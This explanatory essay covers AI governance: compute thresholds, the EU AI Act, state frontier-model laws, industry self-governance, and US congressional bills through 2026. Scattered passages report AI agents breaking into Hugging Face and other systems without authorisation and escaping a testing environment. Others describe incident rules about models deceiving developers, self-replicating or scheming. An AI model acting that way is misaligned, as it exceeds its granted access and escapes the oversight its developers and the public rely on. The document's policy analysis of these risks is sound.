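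Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which generally favours regulation through compute, concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many such measures. Both nevertheless disagree with Hooker about what follows from this trend.

Hooker also found the legal definitions too vague to apply. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one input, and the rules did not specify whether to count the compute used to train all the parts. They also did not specify how to count compute for a product that combines several models, or for a model that one company trains and another improves.

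Biden's order had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used six times that amount without appearing more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also fall under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, by keeping biological data just below half of the total. The rule could therefore cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one, which makes this Hooker's most convincing example. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure about a threshold for biology. Researchers had not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, which allows many more laboratories to build them.

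Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter for identifying which models companies should report to officials and test. The safeguards a model needed would then depend on its test results. The European Union uses a similar filter for websites, requiring any platform with 45 million monthly users there to assess the risks it poses to society. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy, would apply regardless of compute.

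This answers many of Hooker's objections about harmless models. She complained, for example, that two models with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. If the only consequence is a report and some tests, the safer model's developer loses little and can use the tests to show the difference. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would be required to examine them.

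Regulators can lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, so that it still covers models with the same abilities, but it will then apply to companies with less and less money. They can raise it to keep the number of companies small, but then more capable models will fall below it. If they leave it unchanged, the number of models above it will still rise as the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

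Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust each year to cover a fixed share of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. Cohere similarly recommended moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers. Heim and Koessler discussed a threshold tied to the compute of the largest existing model, or to a tenth of it. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's work manageable, but it would release some models from scrutiny only because larger ones had appeared. Officials would therefore need evidence that the older models were harmless or that society had learned to defend itself against them.

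### Compute spent after pre-training

Most of the compute for a language model goes into pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples and may connect it to other software. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later steps can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and the highest share they knew of for a general model was 14 per cent.

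Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. The known scaling laws describe that stage, and adding 1 per cent for fine-tuning would rarely change the result. Thousands of companies also fine-tune other companies' models and would otherwise have to recalculate the total each time. Regulators could allow for later improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Heim and Koessler did not expect such improvements to let a model catch up with one that had used hundreds of times more compute.

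That view was reasonable in mid-2024, before companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it if its user spends enough on computing to run it. Regulators could not easily include this computing in the count, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The paper suggests that a rule might also cover some systems above a second, lower training threshold. It also notes a limit to the problem, since someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it without further research.

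Running a model with extra computing costs more, which also limits who can do it. A government could pay for it, but a criminal with a modest budget may not be able to. Officials had planned to look for spending by developers before training, but the cost no longer falls only on developers at that stage.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another weakness of compute thresholds: distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities with much less compute and may stay below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) nonetheless supports thresholds as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models for further attention. Thresholds remain useful for finding the companies that train the largest models, but are much less reliable as proof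 that all models below them are safe.

### The EU threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Outside estimates place GPT-4 above it. The act presumes that a general-purpose model over the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. Heim and Koessler describe what follows for the developer, who must:

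- notify the European Commission within two weeks;
- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The act requires more than the reporting in Biden's order, but it is more flexible about which models it covers. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. It can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as their data, abilities and number of users, which addresses the main weakness of a filter based on compute.

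The European count is also broader. A recital, a part of an EU law that explains its purpose, says the total should include compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. That would cover some distillation, but it requires the repeated recalculation that Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In mid-2026 the Illinois bill had passed but still awaited signature. All three place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which must also exceed a revenue threshold. That threshold partly addresses the worry that falling costs will bring small companies under the rules.

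A large developer must publish a document explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use a model internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. All three measures require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including certain deaths and injuries and cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The measures differ mainly in their deadlines and additional requirements.

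| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Tell staff about their rights as whistleblowers and give them an anonymous way to report concerns |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeated violation | Keep details of ownership and business up to date with the state |
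| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeated violation | The California and New York duties, and independent audits |

California requires a regular review of whether its definitions need updating, and New York gives officials power to make detailed rules, so neither state has to keep the 10^26 figure indefinitely. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress uses the same figure.

The incident reports describe what a model did, which officials cannot learn from a count of operations. Anthropic and OpenAI had both suggested in 2023 that developers announce training runs in advance, but none of the duties that the Future of Privacy Forum lists requires this. The states therefore make little use of a developer's ability to calculate compute before training. They use compute mainly to decide which companies must publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong.

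## The Frontier Model Forum and industry self-governance

The safety plans that California and New York now require from large developers began as a voluntary practice. In 2023 several companies offered to govern themselves, at least until the government was ready, and the White House encouraged them. The companies' engineers knew the models better than any official and were the first to see how a new one behaved. A company could change its testing procedure in a week, whereas Congress might need years to pass a law. Companies could also try practices that nobody yet knew how to regulate, and legislators could later adopt the ones that worked.

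Three years later, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still making a version of this argument, saying that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom" (Borak, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that spends two extra months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so both can be more careful if they follow the same standard. But a company can abandon a voluntary standard when a competitor gets ahead, which is a good reason to agree with Anderljung and colleagues that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models.

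### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to:

- test their models before release, using their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
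- protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses;
- give priority to research on social risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy;
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

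It was easy to check whether a company had published a report, but hard to check whether it had given "priority" to research on discrimination. ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, listed that promise next to an equally open-ended one about society's challenges. The testing promise was more specific, but WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that many AI companies already did red-teaming. The Associated Press noted, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the companies had not said who would audit them or hold them accountable. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company that skipped a test it had publicly promised faced some legal risk if someone found out.

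The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt, as it probably would have been under the licence Altman proposed. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was coming.

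### How the founders set up the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, five days after the first White House event. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of tasks and are more capable than the best existing ones.

This definition compares models with one another, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier models by the danger they could pose. Read literally, it excludes every model already in use, because no existing model can exceed the best existing model. Yet the founders opened membership only to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models "as defined by the Forum", so they presumably meant the most capable models and those close to them. The error does little harm in an industry group's membership rules, but in a statute, every developer could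 have used it to argue that its existing models were exempt.

Members also had to show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The founders did not say how they would judge an applicant's commitment. They gave the Forum four aims:

1. Advance safety research, including independent and standardised tests of models.
2. Identify good practices for developing and releasing models, and help the public understand the technology.
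3. Share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies.
4. Support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks.

The Forum planned to focus its first year of research on a public collection of tests for frontier models. It would have an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but an executive board and a working group would lead it. The founding companies would arrange its charter and funding. They promised to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design, without giving either a vote.

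In October 2023 the Forum appointed Chris Meserole, who had directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, as its first executive director. At the same time it announced an AI Safety Fund to pay independent researchers for work such as better tests of dangerous capabilities. The fund had more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, about a tenth of what Anderljung and colleagues expected one training run at their compute threshold to cost.

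### What the Forum has produced

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, bringing its membership to six. It had not grown further by 4 June 2026, when Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Elon Musk's xAI was not a member.

Much of the Forum's output consists of technical reports and short issue briefs. In early 2025, for instance, it published one brief on how companies should set danger thresholds in their safety policies and another on what they should disclose about biological tests. These papers can spread good methods among members, but no member has to use them.

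Its most practical achievement is an information-sharing agreement, which all the members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals);
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting without human control.

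If Anthropic's staff discover a jailbreak that might also work on Google's model, they can now warn Google confidentially before criminals learn of it, and lawyers will have checked that the exchange does not break competition law. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside it. The update gave no figures and described no case in which a warning had helped. The full agreement is not public, as a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

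Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers only members. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might also informally tell a government agency about a new ability or a worrying test result, on terms that suited both, though the developer would choose what to disclose.

The Forum cannot fine a member, inspect its laboratory or order it to delay a model, and it has no authority over other companies. OpenAI's membership did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

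### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Companies also wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first prominent example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each level had its own requirements for security and release, and Anthropic would test for the next level whenever it increased the effective compute of its models fourfold.

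The policy also required Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The pause would last until the safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute's letter had not included a conditional pause like this, which needed no agreement with competitors or officials. However, Anthropic wrote the tests and judged the results itself.

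The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It had the safeguards ready by then, so the case did not test whether it would stop training.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing much of it with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals will build the most capable models, perhaps with worse safeguards. But the old pledge would have been most useful during close competition,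 when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic still chose to delay its next training run in November 2026, but it could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

### Whether self-governance delays regulation or prepares it

Suspicion of the industry's motives began the day the Forum opened. CNN (2023) observed that developers were uniting around voluntary rules just before American and European lawmakers were expected to push for binding ones. In Fortune, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

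The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although it is registered in the tax category used by trade associations and its members lobby for themselves. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures, then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, many of them voluntary, rather than create entirely new ones. This advice is sensible if those channels work well, but a company that wanted to avoid a legal duty to report would give the same advice.

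Supporters reply that voluntary practices show legislators what to require. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a national system. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would set disclosure rules similar to those of California and New York and require outside auditors, who would also judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make frontier companies publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

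The reply is right about the content of the laws. Legislators have taken written safety frameworks, outside testing and incident reports from practices that companies tried first. They have been less willing to set the limits themselves. Under the Illinois bill, for example, auditors would check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But the voluntary practices did little to create the political will for a law. Australia, for example, acted after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website.

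In Washington the companies' efforts have partly replaced regulation, though not simply because the companies wanted this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards first.

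The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies had responded by planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the federal testing centre. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

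Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also compares the planned body with FINRA. But FINRA's strength comes from the law, which requires almost every American firm that sells securities to the public to join it and puts it under a federal agency's supervision. A standards authority without compulsory membership or federal supervision would have much the same weakness as the Forum. Leading companies could also use it to keep others out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

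### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check it, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

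| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main risks | Biological and cyber threats, discrimination, loss of privacy | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, and models that hack into systems |
| Timing of checks | Mainly before release | During training and after release |
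| Outsiders' role | Help to test models and report flaws | Assess the company's controls |
| Responsibility within the company | Not specified | An oversight team and a board committee |
| Information for the public | Reports on models and labels for AI-generated content | None required by the four layers |
| Relation to law | In force until similar regulations take effect | Possible basis for future laws |

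The accord requires stronger internal controls than the 2023 commitments. Monitoring during training covers the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened, and a board committee has a clear duty to act on a bad report. But the signatories promised less to people outside the company. The auditor reports to the board, so a company could comply with the accord without sharing the findings with the public or the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company could therefore choose an undemanding evaluator, much as a developer could in 2023.

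The signatories of the accord acknowledged that their measures could eventually become law and promised to follow them either way, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. In 2023 the White House had announced voluntary promises while preparing an executive order. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the same day that the country should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. He also spoke of setting up a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry.

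## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and rival plans in Congress

Some members of Congress did not want to rely on the companies' promises. On 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced the first voluntary commitments, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened his Judiciary subcommittee's second hearing on AI rules, with Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, beside him. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and said the country needed an agency to regulate AI. He also wanted the agency to fund research into countermeasures in case an AI system escaped human control.

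### What the witnesses asked for on 25 July

Dario Amodei of Anthropic talked mainly about biological weapons. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, includes his description of a six-month study with biosecurity experts. He said some steps in making a weapon required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks. Models could already supply parts of that knowledge, though unreliably, and he thought they might supply the rest within two or three years. He asked Congress to protect the supply chain for advanced chips and models, fund NIST's work on measurement, and require new models to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government experts.

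That last request went further than Anthropic's June comment to the Commerce Department, which had not said who could block a model's release. Requiring models to pass a test is close to licensing them. Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial suggests that Amodei's forecast has held up less well, at least for beginners.

Yoshua Bengio explicitly called for licences. He wanted licensed developers to have standard duties to assess and reduce harm, and he also wanted independent audits and limits on systems that posed an unacceptable risk. Since no regulation would work perfectly, he also wanted governments to fund research on AI safety and on defences against dangerous systems.

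In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told the subcommittee that he had spent the previous decade studying how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. He proposed a few firm rules that would give people a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine and bar algorithms from deciding to kill human beings. Every system would need an off switch that operated if the system broke into other computers or copied itself. Developers would have to withdraw any system that broke the rules, and Russell did not accept "we can't prevent it" as an excuse.

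Russell's off switch attracted little attention in 2023 but fits the events of July 2026 rather well. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow or shut them down, and that the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so. Russell wanted the system's own behaviour to trigger the switch, whereas an official's order would come later, after somebody had noticed and reported the problem.

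### The framework of September 2023

In May Hawley had preferred lawsuits to a new agency. In June he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have made clear that it did not protect generative AI. The framework they announced on 8 September combined Blumenthal's agency with Hawley's lawsuits. It was a one-page outline with five points:

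- **Licensing.** Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.
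- **Liability.** The oversight body, state attorneys general and private citizens could take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would confirm that Section 230 did not apply.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that seriously abused human rights.
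- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to the data they needed to evaluate it. Users would know when they were dealing with AI, deepfakes would carry a watermark or similar label, and a public database would record serious failures.
- **Consumers and children.** People would have control over their personal data and could ask for a human to review an adverse decision. Companies using AI in high-risk settings would need safety brakes, and there would be strict limits on generative AI for children.

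The senators' framework named GPT-4, which made it stricter than the proposals from Altman and from Anderljung and colleagues, who did not want licences for the models of 2023. It was also much broader, since a firm selling facial recognition to shops would have needed a licence too.

The framework left most of the hard questions open. The senators gave no compute threshold or list of capabilities for deciding which general-purpose models were "sophisticated", and they gave an example of a high-risk use but no definition. The licence conditions described a company's internal programmes, so it was unclear whether a developer would need one licence for its whole business or a separate approval for each model. No test result would automatically have caused a company to lose its licence. The framework also did not explain how licensing would apply to models whose weights anyone could download,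 or how much money the oversight body would have. These omissions made it easier for two senators with different instincts to agree, but someone had to fill the gaps before Congress could pass the framework.

### The hearing of 12 September

Four days later the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal said at the start of the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

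Microsoft supported the framework. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, called it "a strong and positive step" and backed licensing under an independent body, but acknowledged that "a large variety of hugely important details" remained to be worked out. The framework already contained much of what Microsoft had proposed in May, including licences and safety brakes. Smith asked the senators to say more about how the government could use AI to serve people better. He also expanded on Microsoft's earlier idea of using procurement rules, proposing that federal contractors attest that they followed standards based on NIST's framework. This requirement would at first cover only systems that could affect people's rights or access to important services.

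Dally was more guarded. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he accepts that AI in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but dismisses uncontrollable general intelligence as "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give a model. He also said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, contradicting Altman, who had told the senators in May that American influence over the chip supply made international rules realistic. Nvidia was the leading supplier of those chips and stood to lose sales from the framework's export controls, so Dally had a reason to play down their effect. Later events undermined his point about human choice, as OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding to give it to them.

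Hartzog thought Congress might do too little. He considered disclosure, bias testing and ethical principles half-measures that companies would welcome because they left existing business practices alone. He wanted lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty on companies and ban some uses of AI. His objection applies to parts of the framework, particularly its transparency rules, but less to its licensing requirement, because an agency could refuse a licence.

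### The slower and lighter alternatives

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader who controlled the Senate's agenda, announced his own plan, the SAFE Innovation framework, on 21 June. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. The framework listed goals but not rules, which Schumer intended to work out through a series of private "AI Insight Forums", where senators would question executives, researchers, trade unionists and campaigners. Committees would then write bills.

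The first of the nine forums took place the day after Smith testified and brought Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg together with their critics. Hawley objected to letting the heads of the largest technology companies advise senators behind closed doors. A forum on extreme risks, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", did not take place until 6 December, more than a month after Biden had signed his executive order. Russell (2023) addressed it in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*.

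In the House, Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the National AI Commission Act on 20 June. It would have set up a commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party, to recommend a regulatory structure. The commission would have issued an interim report after six months, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that. This was a reasonable way to fill the gaps that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework left, and the balance between the parties might have helped the recommendations survive a change of government. But Congress could not have received the final report before the second half of 2024, when most of its members would be campaigning for re-election.

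Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed the lightest binding rules in November, in the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The bill would not require licences and set rules for systems according to their use. Organisations deploying "high-impact" systems, which help to decide matters such as housing, credit and employment, would send the Commerce Department reports on how those systems worked. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those that run infrastructure, would have to meet federal testing standards, but companies would certify their own compliance, much as American carmakers do.

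Self-certification would not have required a large new agency or caused the delay that makes licensing unpopular. But the bill, like Google's and IBM's plans, was designed around uses of AI, so it might have missed the danger Amodei had described to the subcommittee in July.

### Why Congress passed none of them in 2023

None of these plans became law in 2023, partly because the most ambitious, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, was never a bill that year. Blumenthal and Hawley circulated it for comment, but Congress could not vote on it until they turned it into legal text. Schumer's forums ran until December, so any legislation that depended on their conclusions had to wait until 2024. The House could pass almost nothing for most of October because it had no speaker after Republicans and Democrats voted to remove Kevin McCarthy.

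Senators also disagreed on the central question of how to regulate AI. Blumenthal wanted a licensing agency, Thune wanted companies to certify themselves, and the sponsors of the commission wanted its advice first. Each plan had support in both parties, so the disagreement did not simply follow party lines. Even the short Section 230 bill failed in December, when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz objected.

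Klobuchar had warned in July that Congress might "decay into not just partisanship but inaction" if it did not act soon. Hawley said that in his time in the Senate he had heard much talk about large technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote. Their pessimism proved justified for the rest of that Congress. Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence but left regulation to the committees. The Commerce Committee approved the Thune–Klobuchar bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. Another bill, introduced late in the same Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed within weeks.

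### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill of 2025

The two senators returned to the subject on 29 September 2025, proposing to test models before deciding whether to require licences. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

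Under the bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could release its model once it had joined the programme and handed over what the department asked for, which might include the model's weights and code. The bill sets no score the model must reach. The article describes a ban on selling a system until it meets the bill's safety criteria, which makes the bill sound more like a licensing law than it is.

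The longer-term aim, permanent oversight, is more radical. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* states that Congress should base its regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". The department would therefore have 360 days to send Congress a plan for this oversight, drawing on what the tests had shown about weapons, self-replication and scheming. The version published by the U.S. Senate lists licensing among the subjects for the plan's recommendations. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes with approval in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that even nationalisation is an option.

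This order of work addresses a serious objection to the 2023 framework, which would have created a licensing body before anyone knew how to test the models. It also means delay, because Congress would still have to pass a second law after receiving the plan. By June 2026 Congress had not passed the first. The Senate had referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where neither sponsor had the influence he had on his own subcommittee, and had taken no further action.

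### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The most detailed federal bill came from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. They had developed it from a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. In a release from Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's news of an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment".

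The bill has three tiers. Each tier carries the duties of the ones below it, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents |
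| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

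"Catastrophic risk" means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. This threshold is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind in 2023.

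**Licensed verifiers.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license auditors rather than models. Developers would need no permission to train or release a model, but the largest would have to open their records to an "independent verification organisation" approved by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff. It would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the fault and recommended a remedy, and the developer had failed to act.

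That rule gives verifiers a strong reason to investigate thoroughly. ARC lacked that incentive when OpenAI chose it to test GPT-4, as did the auditors that companies chose for themselves under the 2026 White House accord. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, which auditors under the Illinois bill would not do. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the safeguard depends on how strictly the Under Secretary enforces independence.

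The standard itself is hard to apply. A verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Carpenter and Ezell's objection to drug-style approval, that nobody can put a reliable probability on the harm, applies here too. Two competent verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and neither would be clearly wrong.

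A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The maximum for other breaches would be $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's is $1 million for the whole violation.

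The bill's power to stop a model during development covers the period in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had to report the attack as a loss of control. It is less certain that the Secretary could have stopped the tests beforehand, because he would have needed evidence of an impending disaster on the scale that the bill defines. An emergency order puts the burden of proof on the government, which may have only days to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe.

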